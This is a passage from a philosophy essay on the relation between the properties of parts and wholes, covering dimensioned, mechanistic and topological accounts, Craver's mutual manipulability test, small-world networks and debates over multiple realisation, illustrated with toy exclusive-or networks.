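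According to Aizawa and Gillett, different realisers can contribute quite different powers to the parts, as long as the whole has the powers distinctive of G each time. So realisers need not be causally equivalent, and none of them needs to have G's powers individually. On Kim's view, exclusive-or would have different powers in A and B. Aizawa and Gillett can reply that a property of a whole has powers that its realisers lack, so it cannot simply inherit theirs. This reply works only if the realisers are the properties of the units, because the structural properties of A and B belong to the whole networks and do have the relevant powers.

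The third clause leaves much unsettled. The colour of a unit's casing does not count, because it contributes nothing to the network's ability to compute exclusive-or. But if the OR unit's weights and threshold are ten times larger, the two sets of realisers differ, and under the clause as worded this seems to be a second realisation. Polger and Shapiro think that the account yields far too many realisations, and much of the argument has been about cases such as corkscrews made from different metals and small variations in human colour vision.

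### Properties, individuals and activities

Gillett and Aizawa do not use "realisation" for everything that parts do for wholes. They reserve it for properties, and use "constitution" for the relation between an individual and its parts, and "implementation" for the relation between an activity of the whole and the activities of its parts. Gillett's example of a skeletal muscle involves all three:

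| Relation | What it relates | In a muscle | In network A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | individuals | bundled fibres constitute the muscle | three connected units constitute the network |
| Realisation | property instances | the cells' relations and minute strengths realise the muscle's strength | the weights, thresholds and connections realise computing exclusive-or |
| Implementation | activities | proteins crawling along filaments implement the muscle's contraction | signals passing through the units implement the network's response to an input |

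We describe constitution to answer "What is a muscle?", realisation to answer "Why is it so strong?", and implementation to answer "Why is it contracting now?" The difference between properties and activities is easy to miss in the network, because "computing exclusive-or" could describe either. The network has the property even while its inputs stay the same, and it carries out the activity when somebody flips a switch. Aizawa makes a similar point about colour vision, which a person has even while asleep.

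Aizawa uses these distinctions to answer Polger and Shapiro's complaint that the dimensioned view implies that realisation is everywhere. Individuals and activities are not realised, and Aizawa and Gillett do not think anyone has shown that the properties of basic physics are realised. This limits what can be realised, though the view still implies that realisation occurs throughout chemistry and biology.

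The relations are nevertheless closely connected. Gillett's 2013 account treats constituents as "working parts", whose properties help to realise properties of the whole and whose activities help to implement what it does, so being inside something is not enough to be a part of it. A neutrino passing through a person's body is briefly inside it but has almost no effect on anything there, so it is not a constituent. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they count as parts of cells because of the work they do there.

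Because of these connections, Gillett explains each notion partly in terms of the others. For example, comprising depends on implementation, and constitution depends on both realisation and implementation. Gillett acknowledged in 2002 that the account was "nonreductive", meaning that it does not define realisation in wholly independent terms, but hoped that it would still be illuminating. Philosophers often treat basic notions in this way. But the definitions offer no independent argument to somebody who doubts that there is a single relation between the properties of parts and those of wholes.

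Gillett describes realisation and implementation as relations between things at the same time. Many of the activities that biologists want to explain extend over time, and Gillett accepts that explaining them requires an account of how the activities of the parts are related over time, as well as what implements what at each moment. In a group of neurons that produces a rhythm, for example, one cell's firing may start or stop another's, and the order in which this happens is part of what needs explaining.

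## Realisation by organisation: mechanisms and network topology

Two further accounts of realisation emphasise organisation. On the mechanistic account, the parts of a whole, their activities and their arrangement in space and time together realise what the whole does. On the topological account, the realiser is the pattern of connections across the whole network, whatever components it connects.

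### Mechanistic realisation

Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, explain the mechanistic account with the example of the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a neuron. When sodium channels open, sodium ions flow in and start an action potential, the electrical wave that travels along the neuron's axon. Wilson and Craver point out that scientists who ask what underlies such a thing may be looking for several different kinds of realiser:

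| Kind of realisation | What the realiser includes | In the sodium channel |
|---|---|---|
| Material, for a thing | all the matter in it | the amino acids that make up the protein |
| Aggregate, for a total | the same property in each part | the currents through single channels, which add up to the cell's sodium current |
| Structural, for a shape | the parts and whatever fixes their shape | a sequence with a positively charged amino acid in every third place, which coils into a helix |
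| Mechanistic, for an activity | working parts, what they do and their organisation | the movements that open the channel |

The voltage across a resting neuron's membrane holds the charged helices in place. When the voltage weakens, each helix rotates outwards. This upsets the balance of forces that kept the channel closed, and the protein settles into a new shape with an open pore. In 2006 nobody could yet say exactly how the helices' movement reshaped the whole protein. Wilson and Craver would call this description of the channel's opening incomplete, because a complete one follows the activity from beginning to end without gaps.

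A mechanism is always for something in particular, so it can exclude parts of the material realiser. For example, the stretches of protein that let sodium through a channel and keep other ions out belong to the channel's material realiser, but not to the mechanism by which it opens. Wilson and Craver also allow a realiser to extend beyond the object, since a mousetrap can catch mice only if mice are present.

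Even in network A, the output depends on the speeds of the units. If both inputs switch on together and the AND unit is slower than the OR unit, the output unit receives the signal from OR first and fires briefly before the signal from AND stops it. The output is wrong for a moment, although the weights, thresholds and connections are correct. In the dimensioned schema, steady inputs were a background condition, but on the mechanistic account the speeds of the units are part of what realises the response.

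### Mutual manipulability

Mechanists need a way to tell which parts of a thing belong to a given mechanism. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. The activity of X belongs to the mechanism for what S does if:

1. X is part of S
2. some change to X's activity changes what S does
3. some change to what S does changes X's activity

Craver based the test on experiments that neuroscientists already run. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, backs away when touched on the head. A researcher can silence a sensory neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still backs away, or touch the worm and record from the neuron.

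The AND unit in network A passes this test. Holding it at 0 changes what the network computes, and turning both inputs on makes the unit fire. An indicator lamp that lights up whenever the AND unit fires meets the third condition but not the second. Craver left one-way cases like this undecided and counted a part as irrelevant only if neither kind of manipulation had an effect.

The third condition caused a problem because Craver had borrowed the notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X without also affecting Y by another route. But the response of network A includes the firing of its AND unit. Nobody can intervene on the whole response and then see whether the unit changes as a result, because changing the response already involves changing some of the units. Michael Baumgartner, Alexander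 Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini concluded that the test was incoherent.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, presents the difficulty as an inconsistent triad. Woodward's theory and Craver's test together seem to imply that wholes and their parts cause changes in each other, but there are good arguments against such causation between levels. David Lewis, for example, observed that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. Craver and Bechtel had already proposed to treat apparent causation between levels as a hybrid of causation within levels and constitution between them. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how an experimenter could intervene on a whole with respect to its parts.

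### Matched experiments, and whether constitution survives them

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that experimenters never do this. What they intervene on is the input that starts the process. In the revised test, which the three call matched interlevel experiments, researchers would study the worm's neuron in three ways:

- touch the worm while silencing the neuron, and see whether it fails to reverse
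- stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, and see whether it reverses
- touch the worm, and check that the neuron fires and the worm reverses

Each experiment tests whether an earlier event causes a later one, so no whole has to act on its own parts. If all three succeed, the neuron's firing lies causally between the touch and the retreat. Craver and colleagues hold that this "causal betweenness" is what makes the firing part of the mechanism.

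The experiments must also match, meaning that stimulation must produce the same kind of activity that researchers record after a touch, and in an overlapping range. Suppose that a touch makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but a researcher gets the worm to reverse by driving the neuron steadily at 80 spikes a second. The two results do not match, because they concern different activities. Very strong stimulation can even kill the neuron, which stroking the worm with a hair never does. Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general what counts as a match.

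The revision removes the incoherence, but Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that it also removes constitution as a distinct relation. The revised test concerns a sequence of causes in time, rather than parts and wholes as the original did. Şerban examines classic experiments on the action potential and finds that they meet the new requirements but establish only causal mediation, in which one event affects another by way of a third. Şerban also argues that appealing to levels or to the special explanatory value of constitution does not help. On this view, mechanistic research remains valuable as a sophisticated way of investigating causes at many scales.

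Craver and colleagues nearly concede the point, since they describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. They can add that the worm's retreat simply is the chain of events from touch to reversal, so whatever lies on the chain is part of the retreat. But this follows from how they define the process, so no experiment is needed. Anyone who wants a non-causal relation between parts and wholes will have to argue for it in another way. *Constitutive relevance and interlevel experiments* (Şerban and Holm, 2018) describes one example, an account developed by Baumgartner and the other critics in which constitution is a dependence relation that researchers postulate because of what it explains.

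Şerban's argument applies more directly to activities than to properties. The weights, thresholds and wiring that give network A the property of computing exclusive-or are not events between a cause and an effect. So the constitution of the network's responses could be causal mediation even if the realisation of that property is not causal.

### Whether mechanistic explanation is reductive

In *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, Molina Marchese (2026) argues that mechanistic explanation is reductive. Mechanists often present it as an alternative to reduction, because it links several levels without replacing the higher ones. To explain memory, a mechanist divides it into component operations, locates each one in the brain and combines the results in a model. Molina Marchese argues that this works only if the components belong to stable types that researchers can find again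 in other cases, and that the mechanist then reduces mind to brain by identifying the phenomenon with the type of mechanism the components form.

Molina Marchese doubts that this reduction can succeed. Brain networks change over time, one mechanism may serve several functions, and several mechanisms may serve the same function, so the required type identities may not exist. A mechanist could give up fixed types and treat mechanisms merely as useful descriptions, but Molina Marchese thinks the mechanist could then no longer claim that the explanations show what the phenomenon really is.

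The argument works against mechanists who identify types of phenomena with types of mechanism, but it is not clear that all mechanists must do so. Wilson and Craver, for example, hold that a realiser is sufficient but not necessary for what it realises, which leaves room for other realisers. When Craver and colleagues say that an activity just is the organised activity of its components, they can mean that this is true of each particular occurrence. One worm's retreat on one occasion may be nothing more than one chain of events, even if other retreats involve different chains. This is the token physicalism that Fodor accepted while rejecting reduction. Mechanists do need to recognise the same kind of component in more than one animal, but that is a much weaker requirement than having a single kind of mechanism for every instance of a phenomenon.

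### The pattern as the realiser

Kostić (2016), in *The topological realization*, argues that networks also have a kind of realisation that does not depend on local parts. On this view, the mechanist's realisers are local at every scale, while a topological realiser is global, meaning that it belongs to the network as a whole. Kim's formula for a structural property had a clause for each part and a clause, R, for the relations among the parts. Kostić's realiser corresponds roughly to R without the clauses for the parts.

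Scientists describe such patterns with graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges that connect them. A node's *clustering coefficient* is the fraction of possible edges among its neighbours that actually exist. In a friendship network, this is the fraction of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other. The *average path length* is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

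A small example shows how the two measures can come apart. Number twenty nodes from 0 to 19 around a ring, and connect each to the two nearest nodes on either side, which makes 40 edges. The neighbours of node 5 are 3, 4, 6 and 7. Six edges are possible among them and three exist (3–4, 4–6 and 6–7), so node 5 has a clustering coefficient of 3/6, or 0.5. Every other node has the same coefficient. From any node, four others are one step away, four are two steps away, four are three, four are four and the last three are five. The average path length is therefore

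(4×1 + 4×2 + 4×3 + 4×4 + 3×5) / 19 = 55/19 ≈ 2.89

Replacing the edge between nodes 0 and 2 with one between node 0 and node 10, on the far side of the ring, changes clustering at only four nodes. It falls to 1/3 at nodes 0 and 1 and to 3/10 at node 10, and rises to 2/3 at node 2, which has lost a neighbour. The shortcut has a wider effect on distances, because it also shortens routes between many other nodes. The combined length of the shortest routes between all 190 pairs of nodes falls from 550 steps to 508.

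| | Original ring | After rewiring one edge |
|---|---|---|
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average path length | 2.89 | 2.67 |

Path length falls by about 8 per cent and clustering by less than 4 per cent. (Some researchers instead measure clustering as the share of connected triplets of nodes in the whole network that form closed triangles, which falls from 0.50 to 0.47.) The contrast is greater in larger networks. In a very large ring, one shortcut straight across reduces the average path length by about a quarter and leaves clustering almost unchanged.

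Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz studied this effect in 1998. Regular networks such as the ring have high clustering and long paths, whereas random networks have low clustering and short paths. Adding a few shortcuts to a regular network produces what Watts and Strogatz called a small-world network, with high clustering but short paths. One of their real examples was the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with neurons as nodes and an edge between any two neurons joined by a synapse or a gap junction (a direct electrical link). The network had 282 nodes with an average of 14 edges each. Its paths were nearly as short as those of a random network of the same size (an average length of 2.65, against 2.25), but its clustering coefficient was more than five times as high (0.28, against 0.05). A regular ring with as many nodes and edges would have an average path length of about 10.5 and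 a clustering coefficient of about 0.69.

### Explaining spread and stability

Kostić and Khalifa, in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, define topological explanation. The fact that *a* is F topologically explains why *b* is G if and only if:

1. *a* is F, at least approximately
2. *b* is G, at least approximately
3. F is a topological property
4. G is an empirical property
5. if *a* had been F′ instead of F, *b* would have been G′ instead of G

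The fifth condition, a counterfactual, makes the description explanatory. Kostić and Khalifa's counterfactual for the worm is that its neural network would have transferred information less efficiently if it had been regular or random.

The comparison with a regular network is convincing, because signals would cross about four times as many connections. The comparison with a random network is more doubtful, since a random network has slightly shorter paths than the worm's. Kostić and Khalifa reply in effect that dense local connections also help things to spread. But Krickel, de Bruin and Douw note in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* that one might expect high clustering to slow an epidemic, presumably because infected people would keep meeting others who were already infected. So whether the counterfactual is true of random networks depends on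 what "efficiently" means.

The reasoning about path length doesn't depend on what the nodes are. In *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, Kostić and Khalifa say that it applies whenever something can spread from node to node along the edges. The nodes might be neurons joined by synapses, people who infect one another or people who pass on beliefs. This is why topological properties are so easy to realise in different ways. But how fast something spreads depends on how quickly it crosses each edge as well as on the topology.

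Ecosystem stability is the other standard example. Huneman (2010), in *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences*, argues that ecologists can derive it from the ecosystem's topology without considering causal processes. In a later version, ecosystems are stable when random species die out because they are small-world networks of species, and small-world networks are stable when random nodes disappear. Huneman thought such explanations depend on what would follow if the mathematical theorem behind them were false. Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*, objects that it is hard to make sense of a false theorem being true or a true one being false. Kostić asks instead what would happen if the ecosystem had different predators and prey, and therefore a different topology, and concludes that it would have been unstable without its small-world structure.

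This is easier to test, but it may not always be true. If stability means that the surviving nodes stay connected, the original ring of twenty is also stable, because removing any one node leaves the others connected, yet the ring has no shortcuts and is not a small-world network. Ecologists would need to say which kind of stability they mean and which other topologies lack it.

Some network properties also depend on more than topology. Networks A and B have the same connections as all the other networks that Bland sorted, most of which do not compute exclusive-or. The topology of A is therefore not sufficient for exclusive-or, so the realiser must also include the weights and thresholds. The same may be true of living circuits, which can share a wiring diagram but differ in the strength of their connections.

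### The mechanists' reply

Many mechanists accept that topology can explain, but only when it describes real causal organisation. Craver argued for this in 2016 using models of functional connectivity in the brain. The nodes in these models are often small cubes of tissue in a scan, or electrodes placed at regular intervals on the scalp, and an edge between two nodes means that their activity is correlated. Craver objected that "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". Such a model may be evidence about the brain without explaining it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but does not explain it.

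In their paper on decoupling, Kostić and Khalifa set out four requirements for a topological explanation to be mechanistic. Its nodes must represent parts or activities, its edges must represent interactions, the organisation of these must be responsible for the phenomenon, and the phenomenon must be at a higher level than the parts. The explanation of the worm's efficiency meets all four, so it is both topological and mechanistic.

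Their counterexample is a 2011 study of the macaque cortex by Yusuke Adachi and colleagues. Some pairs of cortical areas have correlated activity even though nerve fibres connect them only indirectly, through a third area. Adachi and colleagues wanted to know why these indirect links contribute so much to the correlations across 39 areas. They simulated thousands of random networks, some with the same clustering as the macaque cortex and others sharing different features of its anatomy. The best match came from networks with the same frequency of three-node motifs, which are small patterns of connection among three areas.

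Kostić and Khalifa argue that this explanation is not mechanistic, because it counts motifs anywhere in the cortex, even those with no causal connection to the areas in question. They add that it explains the behaviour of parts by a property of the whole network, whereas a mechanistic explanation would explain the whole by its parts. The second point is stronger, because the first relies on what the model implies would happen if only the disconnected motifs changed, not on an observed change in a brain.

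Even so, Kostić and Khalifa concede a good deal to the mechanists. They suggest also requiring that nodes represent real parts or activities and that edges represent real interactions, which would exclude models that only record correlations. Under this condition, a topological explanation need not describe a mechanism for the phenomenon, but it must still describe something causally organised.

In that paper, they were willing to agree with Craver that functional connectivity does not explain. In *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?* they argue that it sometimes does, even if all explanations have to be causal or mechanistic. They think critics interpret the models too "austerely", by considering only what single nodes and edges represent. On that reading, the worm's network would explain nothing either, since no single synapse relates small-world structure to efficiency.

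Kostić and Khalifa's main example is a study of epilepsy by Robert Helling and colleagues. As patients started or reduced their medication, the average correlation between the signals from their electrodes fell in those who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić and Khalifa interpret a high average as excessive synchronisation of the whole brain, which makes the exact positions of the electrodes unimportant. Helling and colleagues also simulated a network of 128 generic brain units, in which synchronisation and the risk of seizures remained linked when they varied either the strength of the connections or a property of the tissue. Since doctors can change synchronisation with drugs, Kostić and Khalifa conclude that it causes seizures.

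This answers the complaint about arbitrary nodes, but the causal conclusion needs more support. Woodward's standard requires that the drug affect seizures only through synchronisation. If the drug reduces both synchronisation and seizures by calming neurons, synchronisation could still be like the barometer, indicating seizures without causing them. The simulation doesn't rule this out, because changing the connections or the tissue might also affect both.

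Krickel and colleagues offer a way to bring topology into mechanistic explanation. The problem they address is that mechanists explain by the local properties of components, while a property such as being a small-world network is global, and many different local arrangements can realise it. Their solution is to ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and to answer by describing how the actual mechanism differs from those that would have produced the alternative. Sometimes these differences are best described topologically, because the mechanisms that produce each outcome have only a pattern of connections in common.

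Krickel and colleagues apply this to Alzheimer's disease. Yu and colleagues (2017) built network models of patients' brains from 90 regions and five frequency bands of brain activity. The regions with the most connections in healthy people, called hubs, had lost the most connections in patients, and patients whose hubs had fewer connections did worse on cognitive tests. Krickel and colleagues think that listing every connection in every patient would not improve this explanation, because it depends on the damage to hubs that the patients share. They acknowledge that the findings are so far only correlations, and that researchers would have to follow patients over time and model the damage to find out whether it causes the decline.

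## Is the relation between parts and whole a kind of realisation?

Flat theorists, Gillett and the mechanists all accept that the components of a network, suitably organised, determine what the network can do. They disagree about whether this is realisation. In 2008 Polger and Shapiro objected that Gillett had applied a word with an established use to a relation that metaphysicians already had names for. They also argued that the resulting account contradicts itself and explains nothing.

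### The charge of contradiction

Gillett defined realisation as a relation between property instances. Polger and Shapiro's argument against this runs as follows:

1. Everything that is realised is a property instance, and at least one property instance is realised.
2. Some things that are realised are multiply realised.
3. No property instance is multiply realised.
4. It follows from 1 and 2 that some property instances are multiply realised, which contradicts 3.
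5. So 1 is false.

Line 3 looks safe, because a property can recur but an instance of it cannot. Networks A and B both compute exclusive-or, but each network's computing it is a separate instance, with its own set of weights and thresholds.

The weak point is line 2, which requires anything multiply realised to be realised in the sense that Gillett defined for instances. On the later schema that Aizawa and Gillett use, a property is multiply realised when different sets of realisers realise different instances of it. Similarly, a novel can come out in both hardback and paperback, although no single copy is both. The reductio therefore fails against the later schema. It was a fairer complaint about the original definition, which covered only instances and did not explain what it meant for a property to be realised.

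Endicott (2010), in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, offers a different repair. Endicott first defines realisation for properties, then adds that an instance of F is realised when the parts have properties that form a realisation base for F. Both properties and their instances can then be realised, so line 1 is false. Kim had likewise defined supervenience for properties and then extended it to events. (One set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second.) Endicott points out that an argument just like Polger and Shapiro's would imply that Kim contradicted himself too.

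Polger and Shapiro themselves note that line 3 may have an exception, because one continuing pain might have different realisers at different times. Similarly, an engineer could raise both weights of network A's OR unit from 1 to 10, and then its threshold from 1 to 10, and the network would compute exclusive-or throughout. If that change makes a different realiser, a single instance has had two realisers. But Polger and Shapiro reasonably reply that an account of multiple realisation must also cover different individuals, such as A and B.

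Even a sound reductio would not have favoured the flat view over the dimensioned one, since Polger and Shapiro say that it would also apply to Shoemaker's view if he allows instances to be realised. It does not apply to their own account because there the realiser is a concrete thing that plays a role. Aizawa objects in *Polger and Shapiro's Concepts of Realization and Multiple Realization* that explaining how an individual realises a kind does not explain how one kind realises another. This is a serious gap if the account is meant to support Putnam's argument, which concerns mental and physical kinds.

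### Does "in virtue of" explain anything?

Polger and Shapiro's other main objection is that the account is empty. They compare it to the joke explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleepy. To say that a diamond has its hardness "in virtue of" the properties of its atoms is only to say that the hardness depends on the atoms, which we already knew.

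Richard Brown raised a similar difficulty in the comments on Aizawa's blog post *Realization, Multiple Realization, and Levels* (2007). A person sees a horizontal bar in virtue of some neural activity, and has that activity partly in virtue of the light being on, so the light seems to help realise the seeing. Aizawa replied, it seems rightly, that realisers must be properties of the individual or its parts, and the light is not part of the brain. Brown also objected that people have sodium channels all their lives but do not always see a bar. Aizawa answered, again it seems rightly, that the channels are only some of the realisers, and that changes in the others explain when the person sees the bar.

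Brown's remaining point is harder to answer. It also seems natural to say that the person has this neural activity in virtue of seeing the bar, since looking at something else would have produced different activity. Aizawa was willing to accept this, and said that such cases are why the definition includes "but not vice versa". But if the dependence ran both ways, that clause would prevent the activity from realising the seeing at all. A better reply would be that the bar causes the activity and the activity realises the seeing. That reply requires distinguishing senses of "in virtue of", which the phrase itself does not do.

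Polger and Shapiro also complain that Gillett's account uses "realisation" for several relations that are worth keeping apart. Grains of sand contribute to a pile in one way, and molecules contribute to the temperature of a gas in another. The atoms of a diamond and the lever and screw of a corkscrew may contribute in different ways again.

Aizawa's distinction between constitution, implementation and realisation answers the charge that Gillett counts every kind of dependence as realisation, but it does not fully answer the complaint that Gillett's account lumps different cases together. The mass of a pile of sand, the temperature of a gas and the hardness of a diamond are all properties, so Aizawa's scheme treats them all as cases of realisation. But a general relation can have several varieties. Pushing and poisoning are very different ways of causing something, yet philosophers find a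 general theory of causation useful. The complaint therefore shows that the account needs more detail, not that no such relation exists.

### Endicott's demand for an explanation

Endicott agrees with Gillett that parts belong in a theory of realisation, but thinks that such a theory must define its key terms and help to explain how the realised property arises.

An emergentist might hold that whenever parts are arranged in a certain way, a basic law gives the whole a new power that nothing about the parts explains. The parts would then determine the whole's properties, and those properties would contribute causal powers, as Gillett requires. Only the undefined phrase "in virtue of" could exclude this case. Endicott finds the same fault in the 2007 version, which relies on the undefined terms "implement" and "ground". Gillett explains these notions partly in terms of one another, which Endicott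 thinks only makes the circle of definitions larger.

In Endicott's own account, properties P₁ to Pₙ of the parts realise a property F of the whole if and only if:

- the parts have P₁ to Pₙ and the whole has F
- under background conditions B, it is necessary that if the parts have P₁ to Pₙ, the whole has F
- the parts' having P₁ to Pₙ provides a part–whole explanation of the whole's having F, and not vice versa

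The explanation may fall anywhere on a spectrum from simple aggregates to highly organised mechanisms, which Endicott takes from Richard Levins and William Wimsatt. A property passes one of Wimsatt's tests for an aggregate if it survives when we rearrange or exchange the parts. It passes another if the parts don't help or inhibit one another in ways that affect it. The mass of a pile of sand passes both tests.

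Network A fails both. Its AND unit inhibits the output unit, and if an engineer swaps the OR and AND units but leaves the wiring in place, the output is always 0. In network B, swapping the two hidden units does not affect the output, but swapping the "first but not second" unit with the output unit makes B repeat its first input. Both networks are therefore organised systems rather than aggregates. This distinction answers the complaint about lumping while keeping a general relation between the properties of parts and wholes.

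One objection to Endicott's account is that scientists choose explanations partly according to their interests, but a dinosaur's heart pumped blood whether or not anyone would ever explain how. Endicott replies that the parts need only be such that citing them would help someone to understand the property. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the account may have the order wrong. If we think a part–whole explanation succeeds because it describes a real dependence, we need an account of that dependence before we can say which explanations are good. Endicott has made the relation easier to recognise, but may not have explained what it consists in.

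### Combining roles and parts

In an earlier paper, Endicott argued that flat and dimensioned accounts can be parts of a single theory. On this theory, a role-playing property G realises a functional property F of a system *in virtue of* properties P₁ to Pₙ of its parts. In network A, F is the second-order property of computing exclusive-or, G is the structural property that plays the exclusive-or role, and P₁ to Pₙ are the weights, thresholds and connections.

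The flat part of the theory specifies what is realised, and the part–whole analysis explains how it is realised. The weights, thresholds and connections determine G, which in turn determines F, so these are successive steps rather than rival realisers. Endicott thinks the mind–body problem similarly contains two questions. A theory of functional roles mainly addresses the first, about the nature of the mind, and an analysis of parts mainly addresses the second, about how the mind is related to the brain.

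Endicott agrees with Gillett that a structural property such as G must still be broken down into the properties of the parts, but denies that this is a reason to do without G. Endicott's case for combining the accounts is fairly strong, because a flat theorist who says that A's structure plays the exclusive-or role has not yet explained why it can play that role.

Polger and Shapiro had already rejected the suggestion that there are simply two kinds of realisation. They compared it to describing China's political system as a different kind of democracy from the West's. But the comparison works only if "realisation" has a settled meaning, as "democracy" more or less does. Endicott points out that it is a technical term, so philosophers should judge a definition of it by its usefulness. Most philosophers think Putnam used it as a placeholder for a relation still to be specified. In 1983, well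 before Gillett, Robert Cummins explained a system's properties by the properties and organisation of its components. Even Shoemaker, who refused to call the properties of individual parts realisers, allowed that a "microphysical state of affairs" involving all the parts can realise an instance of a property of the whole.

### Piccinini's aspect view

Like Gillett, Gualtiero Piccinini uses "realisation" for the relation between the properties of parts and those of wholes, but he understands the relation differently. His *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, which introduces the 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, begins by distinguishing composition, which relates parts to a whole, from realisation, which relates their properties. A whole is what stays the same through some changes in its parts, as a ship does when sailors replace a plank. A realised property is an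 "invariant aspect" of its realisers.

The parts of a ship do many things that the ship does not, such as holding each other together. But Piccinini says that collectively they do everything the ship does. So the ship's properties are aspects of the properties of its parts. Similarly, computing exclusive-or would be an aspect of what the units of network A do together. The AND unit also registers that both inputs are on, which is not part of computing exclusive-or. Network B's units do different things, but computing exclusive-or would also be an aspect of what they do together.

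This resembles the subset account, and Piccinini presents it as an improvement. It also suggests a reply to Gillett's example of the ion channel, whose protein sub-units swivel but do not individually let ions through. Together they do let ions through, so the channel's power is among their collective powers. Gillett would presumably say that a power of all the parts together just is a power of the whole, and that we still need to explain how the powers of the separate parts give rise to it.

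Piccinini also denies that either level is more fundamental. On this view, an aspect is no less fundamental than the thing it is an aspect of, and a whole is no less fundamental than its parts. This conflicts with Gillett's view that a whole has its properties because of its parts, and not vice versa. Piccinini does say we need to know how a higher level's realiser explains it in order to understand that level, so explanation runs from the realiser to the higher level. But if neither is more fundamental, it is unclear why explanation runs that way. The notion of an aspect also needs a fuller definition to meet Endicott's conditions.

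### What a change of words would not settle

Much of Polger and Shapiro's disagreement with Gillett would disappear if everyone called the flat relation "role-playing" and the dimensioned one "part–whole determination". Flat theorists could study how functional properties exist in a physical world, Gillett could study how parts give wholes their properties, and neither would have to deny that the other's relation exists.

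Better terminology cannot settle the disagreements between Endicott, Gillett and Piccinini about how many properties there are and which things have which powers. Endicott thinks that network A has a structural property as well as the properties of its units, while Gillett thinks that such structural properties are superfluous. Gillett also holds that a whole usually has powers different in kind from those of its parts, while Piccinini thinks that the parts collectively have all the powers of the whole.

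There is also disagreement about what follows for psychology. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, mention the dimensioned view as a possible account of multiple realisation that does not rely heavily on comparisons with computers. They now object that both it and the subset view are "broadly reductive", and so are not meant to secure the autonomy Fodor wanted for the special sciences. Aizawa and Gillett defend a form of autonomy for psychology, so the disagreement is over how independent of neuroscience psychology has to be.

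### Whether realisation carries across levels

In a blog post, Aizawa gives several reasons for treating realisation as transitive. If something has property A in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, it seems to have A in virtue of C. People also say that everything is *ultimately* realised in physics, which suggests a series of realisers at lower and lower levels. And scientists sometimes cite more than one level at once. For example, textbooks explain vision in dim light both by how neurons in the retina are connected and by the amount of light-sensitive pigment in the rod cells.

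On Shoemaker's account, realisation is transitive because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set. Transitivity is less certain on Endicott's account, where realisers must explain what they realise. The properties of transistors may explain a unit's threshold, and the threshold may help to explain why network A computes exclusive-or. But a list of all the transistors' properties might not explain well why the network computes exclusive-or, even though those properties would be enough to determine that it does.

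When some copies of network A use transistors and others use relays, Aizawa and Gillett count two realisations of exclusive-or at the electrical level but only one at the level of units. Polger argues in *Two Confusions Concerning Multiple Realization* that multiple realisation is neither absolute nor transitive, and that it depends on the context of explanation. The difference between transistors and relays might then matter to someone explaining how a unit gets its threshold, but not to someone explaining how the network computes exclusive-or. Aizawa and Gillett therefore relativise claims of multiple realisation to levels, which they take to be features of the world, whereas Polger relativises them to what somebody is trying to explain.

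### Making "the same level" precise

Aizawa and Gillett need their same-level clause because they treat realisation as transitive. But Gillett's test for being at the same level, that things do or can take part together in the same causal mechanisms, is ambiguous. If they must do so, the units of A and B are not at the same level, because they belong to separate networks, and the definition excludes the case it was meant to cover. If it is enough that they *can* do so, A and B qualify, since an engineer could wire their units together. It is less clear that a neuron from a bee's mushroom body could ever take part in the work of a human hippocampus.

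Other accounts of levels do not obviously help. For Craver, two components are at the same level if they belong to the same mechanism and neither is a component of the other. This works well within one mechanism but does not allow comparisons between mechanisms. Markus Eronen points out that, on this account, we cannot say that a sodium ion in a memory mechanism in the hippocampus is at the same level as one in the retina.

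Size allows such comparisons, but the working parts of a single mechanism can differ enormously in size. An action potential involves both potassium ions and stretches of membrane. Wimsatt describes levels as families of things that are usually of similar size and interact mainly with one another. That would put neurons in different animals at the same level, but mechanisms that combine ions with membranes still fit this description poorly. So does Aizawa's own example of dim-light vision, where the realisers include both connections between cells and the pigment within them.

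Requiring a single level might also exclude genuine cases. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 2004 that the nervous system can multiply either at individual synapses or with small populations of cells. These look like two ways of multiplying, and the difference in scale seems to be part of what makes them distinct.

A narrower condition might handle most cases without a general theory of levels. The properties of molecules help to realise those of the neurons they make up, so the neurons and the molecules do not provide two realisations of a pain. Aizawa and Gillett could therefore require that, for two sets of properties to count as two realisations, no property in either set helps to realise a property of the same kind as one in the other. This would prevent network A's units and transistors from counting as two realisations of exclusive-or, while still allowing A's units and B's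 units to do so. The condition would probably need refining, because an ion can be a working part of one mechanism and a part of a working part in another, and the condition might then exclude two mechanisms that really are different.

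## When do different parts count as different realisations?

Two sets of parts can be at the same level and still be too alike to count as two realisations. Corkscrews are the standard example. In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro say that two corkscrews that differ only in the colour of their handles are not two ways of realising a corkscrew, because colour is irrelevant to being one. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether corkscrews made of different metals count as different realisations.

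Shapiro proposed in 2000 that realisers are different only if they differ in causally relevant properties, meaning properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity. A waiter's corkscrew has one lever, which rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two arms that the user pushes down. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* explains that Shapiro counts these as different realisations because they work on different mechanical principles. He doesn't count a steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one as different realisations, because the choice of metal doesn't affect how they pull corks.

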